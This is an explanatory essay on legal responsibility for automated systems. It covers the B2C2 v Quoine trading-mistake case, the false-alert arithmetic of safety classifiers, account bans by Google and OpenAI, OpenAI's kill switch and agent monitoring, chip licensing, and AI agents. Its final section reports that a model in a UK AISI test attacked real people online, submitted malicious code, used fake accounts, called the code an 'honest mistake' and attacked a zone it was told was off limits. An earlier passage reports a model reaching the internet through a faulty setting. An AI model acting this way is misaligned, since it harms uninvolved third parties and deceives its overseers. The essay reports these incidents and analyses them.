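1. On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine received no warning because the alert for this kind of error was switched off.
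2. Over the next six days, other users filled the old orders and the order book emptied.
3. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform constantly estimated what it would cost to close their positions at the prices on its own order book. By the night of 19 April, few normal offers were left, so the estimate jumped and the platform treated both customers as unlikely to repay.
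4. The platform automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, however high.
5. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the book. Finding too few, it used a fallback and offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each. Those offers became the cheapest ones left, and the platform matched them with the customers' orders.

The market rate had been about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at that rate, and received 3,092.5 bitcoin. The customers did not have that much. The platform sold some 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf when Pulsar owned about 13.5, because Quoine had not built in a check that the customer had enough bitcoin.

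Quoine's forced purchases were meant to recover loans from customers in difficulty, but they fired falsely because its own order book had failed. The fallback price worked much like a dead-man switch, except that the signal that stopped came from a market rather than a person. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote almost all of the program, called it a "circuit breaker". Later steps in the program needed a price, so without a fallback it would have stopped working whenever the book was empty. Boonen first set the fallback very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10.

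At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments.

### Why Quoine had to argue mistake

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement posted on its website a month earlier, which warned that it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine could not add a term to its contracts by posting what looked like a list of risks without telling anyone. In their view, the warning would not have helped Quoine even if it had been a term, because it concerned prices that differed from what the customer had meant to enter, and B2C2's program had offered exactly the price Boonen gave it.

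Quoine therefore argued that the trades were invalid for unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside under the more flexible rules known as equity if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

The majority thought that Pulsar and Tomita had been mistaken about the circumstances of the trades, not about a term of the contracts. The two customers had assumed that the platform would work properly. The majority relied on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer is bound unless the age of the oats was part of the bargain, even if the seller knows what he believes.

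That was enough to defeat Quoine at common law. But the judges left open whether equity can also correct a fundamental mistake about circumstances, so they then considered what B2C2 had known.

### The majority's answer: the programmer, up to the moment of contract

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew when he wrote the program, rather than what people knew when it traded at midnight. If only their knowledge at midnight counted, anyone who traded by program would be safe from the doctrine of mistake, however absurd the price. The majority on appeal agreed with the judge because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so its midnight offer followed from a choice Boonen had made by June 2016.

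The majority also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that a fault was emptying the order book, and had left his program running in the hope of a windfall, a court would take that knowledge into account. The reasoning resembles that in *Miller*, where a man became guilty by ignoring a danger after he discovered it.

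The majority's test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected to the trial judge's approach, arguing that nobody could know of a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that a programmer need only have contemplated the kind of mistake, not its details. This is a good reply, because a programmer can plan to profit from other people's errors without knowing who will make them or when. Fischer and Tognazzini defend tracing in much the same way.

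The majority accepted the trial judge's findings that Boonen had no such plan. He knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at the fallback price. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at that price and had not considered what might lead them to. He had never thought about customers with borrowed ether, and he did not learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades. The majority wrote that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to foresee the trades. They regarded his morning email as too late to count. If anything, it helped him, because someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to report one urgently.

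This test risks rewarding programmers for not thinking. Boonen succeeded partly because he had not asked who would pay 250 times the market price. The law limits this benefit by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge, and in equity a court can also ask what a reasonable person would have known. But a programmer who is merely incurious still has an advantage, because the court must also find unconscionable conduct before it intervenes in equity.

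### Lord Mance's answer: a reasonable trader who sees the trades

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening on the exchange could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a fundamental error. He thought the answer would be the same whether the trader considered them in advance, at midnight or at breakfast.

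Lord Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", thought the majority's approach left out the evidence that matters most in an ordinary case of mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will see the slip at once. A court that asks only what Boonen believed when he wrote the code cannot consider the state of the market on 19 April. Boonen had defended the fallback price as a precaution against "unfathomable" market events, but no such event had occurred, and he could confirm this within seconds because his firm was connected to 15 exchanges.

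He agreed with the majority that the common law could not provide a remedy, because treating the contract as void from the start could harm an innocent person who had since bought the bitcoin. Equity is more flexible, since a court can refuse to undo a contract when others have come to rely on it. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the trades would have been just as absurd if nobody had been at fault and a mouse had chewed through the cable to the Quoter Program.

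The majority objected to letting the parties review a bargain afterwards, because both sides had accepted that programs would make contracts they had not seen, and neither had negotiated a right to review them. Lord Mance answered that judges created the law of mistake for people whose contracts failed to provide for a problem. That is generally true, but Quoine's contract did provide for the problem by making filled orders irreversible.

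His claim that the trades could be reversed without harming anyone is also weaker than it looks. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance noted that nobody had argued that these sales prevented a reversal. In another case such sales might prevent one, because a program can sell what it gained long before its owner learns of the trade.

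### Two programmers with the same fallback price

Suppose two programmers each set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin and sell ether at that price on the night of 19 April. Anna wants her program to keep running when the order book is empty. Ben has read how the exchange closes customers' positions, and hopes a breakdown will one day force someone to buy from him.

Under the majority's test, Anna keeps her bitcoin, as B2C2 did. Ben might keep his too, although he appears to fail the test because he foresaw the kind of mistake that occurred and set out to exploit it. His customers were mistaken only about whether the platform was working, and on the majority's reasoning that does not make a contract void at common law. A court could take the bitcoin from Ben only by deciding that equity covers mistakes about circumstances, a question the majority left open. Ben can also deny that only a mistaken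 buyer would have accepted his offer. He may say that he was thinking of a genuine panic, and that will be difficult to disprove if he was careful about what he wrote down.

Under Lord Mance's test, the result depends on what happened in the market, not on what the programmer wanted. Both programmers must give the bitcoin back, because a reasonable trader would see the same obvious error in either set of trades. If ether had really become 250 times more valuable overnight, both could keep the bitcoin, even though Ben's hopes would be no more honourable.

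Lord Mance's test treats Anna and Ben alike, so it is a poor guide to blame. It is better suited to deciding who should keep the bitcoin. Returning a windfall is not a punishment, so Anna's innocence is not a strong reason for her to keep about 250 times what her ether was worth.

The best argument for the majority's result is Quoine's own conduct. Quoine forgot the update, ran without the alert, omitted the check on customers' funds and wrote the clause that made trades final. If it has to pay for the consequences, exchanges have a reason to take more care. The amount Quoine owed was still undecided, because the trial had dealt only with liability. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that the order would have caused substantial hardship.

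The ruling binds Singapore's lower courts but not courts elsewhere, and it is unclear whether any court has yet applied the majority's test to another mistaken trade. It also leaves open whose knowledge counts when a program learns. The majority could trace B2C2's offer to Boonen's state of mind because he had typed in the price, but nobody types in each price that a trained model might offer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for such systems.

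### Rules that attribute a program's contracts to its user

Legislators have mostly dealt with the easier question of whether programs can make binding contracts at all. In the United States, programs can do so under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*) allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

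The Act would not have settled the dispute over B2C2's trades. It lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with a program, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule would not apply to the trades at midnight on 19 April, because no individual made an error then. The Act generally leaves errors by programs to the ordinary law of mistake, so an American judge would still have to decide whose knowledge counts.

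UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a model for national laws on automated contracts in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in a resolution passed without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not, the model attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and that person cannot disown the action merely because the result was unexpected.

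UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the text lists factors that help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the forced purchases, all three seem to point to Quoine, which ran the system to recover its own loans. The law of agency might still make the customers parties to the trades. Lord Mance thought it odd that the trial had focused so heavily on what the customers believed, when Quoine's computer had placed the orders.

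Attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind. UNCITRAL considered adding a separate rule on what a party knows or intends when its system acts. One suggestion, close to the majority's approach in Quoine, was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL decided to leave the matter to judges.

They did include an optional rule, Article 8, on unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party cannot rely on an action by the other's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the relying party knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect it. The rule covers learning systems as well as deterministic ones, and it does not require unconscionable conduct.

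Article 8 seems to favour Quoine's customers, who could hardly have expected to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. But it does not specify when B2C2 should have known this. B2C2 was unaware of any problem at midnight but had realised by 6.15 that something had broken. A judge who agreed with Lord Mance would ask what a trader watching the exchange would have known, while one who followed the majority would ask what Boonen knew before the trades. B2C2 could also argue that everyone had agreed to a different rule by accepting Quoine's "irreversible" clause.

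Businesses can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing better contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft. An exchange could, for example, promise to cancel any trade whose price differs from the price on other markets by more than a stated amount, and tell its customers so before they trade.

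## Automated AI safeguards: bans, reports and shut-offs

Boonen typed one fallback price into B2C2's program, and judges could ask what he had in mind when he chose it. A company that runs an AI service also sets thresholds in advance, but it applies them to millions of people it knows almost nothing about. A classifier scores each message or image, say from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles material the company wants to catch. When a score reaches the threshold, the service may block the reply, pass the request to a more restricted model, close the account, or alert staff who can report the user to the police.

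### What the threshold decides

Suppose a service handles 10 million chats, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous chats and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Correct alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95, which leaves five dangerous chats undetected.
- False alerts: 0.001 × 9,999,900 = about 10,000.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the classifier's alerts are correct, even though it classifies about 99.9% of chats correctly. Harmless chats outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one, so a tiny error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

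The company can change these results by moving the threshold, without improving the classifier. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented figures.

| Threshold | Dangerous chats caught | Dangerous chats missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.90 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 catches 35 more dangerous chats and adds 9,900 false alerts, or about 283 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.70 catches only four more, with 22,500 false alerts for each. Whether the extra catches justify the false alerts depends on what an alert does. Annoying 22,500 users may be acceptable to prevent a killing if the chatbot merely declines to answer, but having police search each person's home clearly is not. A company therefore needs a different threshold for each action.

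A user's risk of a false alert also grows with the number of chats. If errors were random and affected 0.1% of harmless chats, someone who had 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, false alerts probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

Human review only partly solves the problem of false alerts. At ten minutes each, the alerts in the middle row would take about 1,680 hours to review. Even if reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alerts and upheld 95% of the correct ones, they would still pass on about 100 harmless chats and 90 dangerous ones.

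### A father's photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press called Mark, photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) reports that he learned of a problem two days later. Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*.

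Google also reported Mark to the authorities. San Francisco police served search warrants on the company for his messages, photos, internet searches and location data, according to Gizmodo. The police concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark lost emails, contacts and pictures of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. The day after Mark's troubles began, the same thing happened to a father in Houston who had taken photographs at a paediatrician's request.

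Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* reports that the company disabled 270,487 accounts between January 2020 and June 2022, and claims an "incredibly low false positive rate". It attributes that rate to comparing uploads with confirmed abuse images, but Mark's pictures were new, so there was no confirmed copy to match. The EFF, a digital civil liberties group, blames AI for misjudging the photograph. Even if only one in a thousand of the disabled accounts belonged to an innocent person, that would be about 270 people.

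The classifier's mistake is easy to understand, because a photograph taken for a doctor may look exactly like one taken by an abuser, and the image doesn't show why it was taken. Google's staff are harder to excuse. Employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family photographs, according to the EFF, and the review team also flagged a video, according to a copy of the Times report in the AI Incident Database. Google rejected his appeal within days without explaining why, and rejected him again after he sent it the police report clearing him. By then the company had far more information than the classifier had used, so it could no longer blame the software.

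American law partly explains this behaviour. A company that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house, although it does not have to search for any. It faces penalties for knowingly failing to report, but is liable for a mistaken report only in narrow circumstances, such as malice, so staff who are unsure have a strong incentive to report. But the law requires only the report, and Google chose to keep the account closed after police had cleared its owner.

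Whether a person looked at the material can also matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known abuse images and reported them, although no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open the attachments, because the automatic match was not a human inspection that officers could repeat.

### The account that OpenAI closed

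On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). One lawsuit alleges that the automated flag was for "gun violence activity and planning".

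The classifier therefore worked as intended, and the later steps depended on people. According to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting Canadian police, but that the company's leaders refused. The plaintiffs attribute the decision to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. An OpenAI executive called it "absolutely false" that the officer was involved, Claims Journal (2026) reports. No court has yet decided who is right.

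The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Banning a dangerous user doesn't stop them from attacking a school, and it tells them that someone has noticed. The company also stops seeing what they type unless it can recognise their next account.

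By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government sued in October. OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada, as Proctor reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On 3 December federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the ChatGPT conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. On 7 December OpenAI asked for dismissal on a different ground, that it had no legal duty to warn the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

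### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known American exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty". Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and is trained to judge threats, a chatbot company has a record of typed words, possibly fiction, from one user among hundreds of millions.

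American negligence law sometimes requires people who take on a protective task to perform it carefully, even if they had no duty to start it. One argument for the plaintiffs is that OpenAI took on such a task when it chose to look for violent users and have staff review them. The company could reply that nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on that review, and that punishing companies for what they find would encourage them to stop looking.

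The other way is to argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If that advice contributed to the attack, OpenAI looks more like Miller, who set his mattress on fire, than like a bystander. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals show that ChatGPT often behaved well, but they don't show what it told her at other times.

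Even if there was a duty, the plaintiffs must show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented a shooting the following February. Altman has apologised for not making that call, but that is not evidence of what the police would have done.

The threshold arithmetic gives OpenAI a reason not to report every alert, since police who received 10,000 false reports would soon stop reading them. That defence is weaker here because the staff had already read the conversations when they debated what to do about this one account. If a dozen reviewers did think the danger was imminent, their managers needed a better reason to overrule them than the general unreliability of classifiers.

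In Mark's case, staff refused to override an automated decision against an innocent man. A reviewer at OpenAI made the opposite mistake in a Californian stalking case, overriding a ban too readily, if the plaintiff's *Complaint* (2026) is accurate. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. The next day a member of the safety team decided that the suspension was a mistake, although the chat logs named people he was targeting, according to the lawsuit as described in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about his former girlfriend. A judge has since ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked.

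OpenAI now reports more people to law enforcement. It made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but published nothing to put that number in context, as Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Without knowing how many referrals led police to a real threat, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is still missing dangerous users or has begun reporting harmless ones, such as novelists. OpenAI is also automating more of its safeguards. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

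### When European law treats a score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

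A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited a version of this tactic in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

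The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to give the loan applicant a proper answer, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The ruling places responsibility on whoever produces the score, even if someone else acts on it. This helps a customer whose bank freezes an account using a fraud detector bought from an AI company, because the customer can demand answers from the company that understands the detector.

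The ruling applies less clearly when the same company calculates the score and employs the reviewer, and much then depends on whether the reviewer really decides. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had been involved, but the court found their part little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The same objection could be made to a moderator who has thirty seconds per case and agrees with the classifier every time.

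Article 22 would have been of limited use to someone like Mark. Losing an email account, a phone number and years of photographs is probably a significant enough effect to meet its threshold. But Google's employees had looked at his pictures and still got it wrong, and the right to a human decision does not guarantee a good one. Article 22 also does not help the families in Tumbler Ridge, because it protects the person being scored rather than anyone that person might hurt.

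The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties that apply even when a human decides. A hosting service that removes content or suspends an account for breaking the law or its terms must give the user a clear statement of reasons, including any use of automation. Online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that spread users' content to the public, must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automation alone. A private photo backup generally falls outside that definition, so its user may be entitled to reasons but not to the complaints process.

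Article 18 of the Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life has happened or is likely to. Unlike the *Tarasoff* rule, this duty does not require an identifiable victim. It would fit the facts of the Tumbler Ridge shooting well, but the shooting happened in Canada, and it is debatable whether a chatbot company "hosts" its users' conversations.

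### Immunity in the United States

American law gives banned users much less recourse. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from liability for action taken "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if its judgment is wrong. Congress wanted companies to be able to remove such material without paying for each mistake, much as exchanges can halt trading without compensating every seller.

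In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that a security company could not claim immunity under the good-faith provision for blocking a competitor's software as a potential threat if its real purpose was to harm the competitor. The provision also concerns restricting access to material, so it does not obviously cover an accusation made to the police. The separate protection for reports covers such accusations when they involve abuse images.

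Section 230 also does not clearly protect a company that fails to warn. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find victims and told nobody. The same appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because she wanted the company to pass on a warning, not change what its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the company had a duty to warn. OpenAI disputes having such a duty.

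### Stopping a model on command

A safeguard can also stop the AI system itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's protections from training to public release. One is a central system for its research computers that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

To stop a job, someone sends its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job asks to run the model, the computer checks its permission and refuses. The delay occurs because the computers store recent permissions for a short time, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring software can also pause a job directly, without an order from a person. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again. That makes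 it a fail-safe dead-man switch, at least for research, where a false stop mainly wastes the company's time and money.

The speed of the switch may matter less than the decision to use it. In September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. A 35-second stop would have saved little of that time. OpenAI's research jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

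SecurityWeek describes a rule that falls between these two arrangements. Urgent alerts page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still give the order, but they must give it if they are unsure. This also makes responsibility clearer, because an engineer who lets a job run after 30 minutes of doubt has broken the rule, while one who pauses a harmless job has followed it.

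OpenAI's customers face a more automatic cut-off. Their AI agents may send emails, change files or handle sensitive data, and a monitor reviews their actions while they work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitor can stop some agents without a human order and may flag legitimate work. Customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Because the monitor works slightly behind the agent, it may stop the agent only after a harmful action is complete, and stopping the agent does not undo that action.

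### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Some researchers want to build the cut-off into the hardware. Most advanced AI runs on specialised chips, and governments that restrict the export of these chips have trouble finding smuggled ones. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence from a regulator. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding such a scheme to existing chips through a software update. The owner would load a new licence before the old one was used up, but a smuggler could not get one.

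The same mechanism could stop a company that illegally trained a dangerous model. Regulators could refuse to renew the licences for its chips, so they would not have to find the computers or unplug them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches, which its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. An attacker could steal the key used to sign licences and keep smuggled chips running, or disable the licensing office, which would eventually stop other users' chips as their licences expired.

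Ordinary renewal failures would also matter. If a million chips each needed a new licence every week and 99.999% of renewals succeeded, 520 of the 52 million renewals a year would fail. Monthly licences would cut the failures to 120, but a smuggled chip could then run for up to a month before stopping. Choosing the licence length, like setting any trigger's threshold, means trading false firings against missed ones.

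A chip whose licence lapses stops in the same way whether its owner was using it to build a weapon or to run a hospital's heart monitors. Regulators could reduce the danger with a grace period, or by slowing the chip rather than stopping it. They could also exempt hospitals, but smugglers would then have a reason to pose as hospitals.

### Who answers for a stopped hospital system?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent overnight to move prescriptions to a new records system. The agent cancels a ward's old entries, but a monitor detects the bulk deletion of medical records and stops the agent before it writes the new ones. In the morning the nurses have no drug charts, and a patient who misses a dose of a blood thinner has a stroke.

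The patient would normally sue the hospital first, since it owes her a duty of care and she has probably never heard of the AI company. The hospital would struggle to argue that the stop was unforeseeable. OpenAI's guidance, for instance, warns customers of false flags and advises them to require human approval for consequential actions. A hospital that knew this and kept no backup of its drug charts would be much like State Rail, which relied on a pedal it had been told might not work. The contractor who wrote the agent may share the blame, because the agent deleted the old entries before writing the new ones, which made any interruption dangerous, including a power cut.

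The company that set the monitor has a reasonable defence. A malfunctioning agent might delete in bulk, and a monitor that never stopped harmless work would miss many disasters. The company's warning to customers helps it less against the patient, who never saw it, just as a notice about a spring gun meant nothing to a child who could not read. She would still have to show that the company was careless. Her best argument might be that the company knew hospitals used its agents but gave them no quick way to reach someone who could restart one after a stop, leaving them without an override when minutes mattered.

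In the European Union, an injured person may not need to prove carelessness. New product-liability rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software as a product. When a court decides whether a product meant to prevent harm was defective, it must consider the product's failure to prevent that harm. This would help a patient injured because a cut-off silenced an AI heart alarm. It would help less in the prescriptions case, where the manufacturer could argue that the agent was a clerical tool and that the hospital had used it unsafely.

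An expired chip licence would spread responsibility further. If the hospital's cloud provider forgot to renew it, the provider is the obvious party to blame. If the regulator's system failed, the regulator had set a condition that its own mistake could trigger, but suing it might be difficult. For example, American law generally protects the federal government from claims over policy choices, which might include the decision to use short licences without a grace period. The hospital might then be the only party that could realistically be sued, although it had no say in the licence and may not have known that its chips needed one.

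The regulator would bear much more responsibility if an official deliberately refused a renewal, knowing that the chips ran a ward's heart monitors and that the hospital had no replacement. The chips would stop automatically, but the official would have chosen that outcome knowing which patients it would affect.

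## AI agents acting on earlier instructions

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and an email account. Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop tells an agent to reorder inner tubes whenever fewer than ten are left, and goes home. Her condition is as exact as a spring gun's tripwire, but a spring gun can only fire where its owner aimed it. Once stock falls below ten, the agent still has to choose how to find a seller, place an order, pay, and deal with anything that goes wrong.

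The owner therefore knows less about what may happen than Edward Briney, who had aimed his gun at leg height. But unlike his shotgun, an agent can stop and ask her before it does anything unusual. The judges in *Ceballos* objected that mechanical devices have no discretion, but an agent has something that works like discretion, and the owner is relying on it.

One man usually bought, aimed and armed a spring gun, but an AI agent's actions depend on three earlier choices that different people may have made. The user gives the instruction. The deployer, the business that sets up the agent, decides which accounts it may access, how much money it may spend, and whether a person must approve each purchase. The developer trains the underlying model, which influences how the agent behaves when the instruction and permissions don't settle what it should do.

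### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The agents started immediately instead of waiting for a trigger, but the researchers had finished giving instructions well before anything went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

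*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target machine got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked there for a related project to tamper with. It chose one belonging to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test and submitted a harmful change. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press for approval and passed the problem off as an "honest mistake". Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

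The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### What each body had set, and what it accepted

AISI was both user and deployer. It wrote the task and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. In some runs, AISI mistakenly told the agent that the part of the network it needed was off limits. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part anyway in seven of its ten runs with that mistake.

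Anthropic had trained the model. It also had some part in the decision to switch off the filters, because AISI could do so only as a trusted testing partner.

Accounts of the agent's instructions differ slightly. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, writes that AISI's rules prohibited certain hacking methods. AISI writes that it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people. Both can be true, since rules against certain hacking methods need not mention either. AISI explains that it did not think such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is intended to make a model act as people want and respect limits.

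AISI was therefore relying on Anthropic's work to fill gaps in AISI's instructions. That was risky, because Anthropic had acknowledged in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". State Rail had made the same mistake in relying on its pedal.

AISI accepted much of the blame. It conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It said its faulty prompts did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating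 dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) stated that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Neither Anthropic nor the UK AISI disputed the basic facts of the cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. It also noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the filters were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already distinguished this test from three of the company's own incidents, in which a misconfiguration accidentally connected its models to the internet.

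Outsiders disagreed about how badly AISI had behaved. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and reasonable practice but had a reservation about the monitoring. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the recent failures at leading AI companies on faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented.

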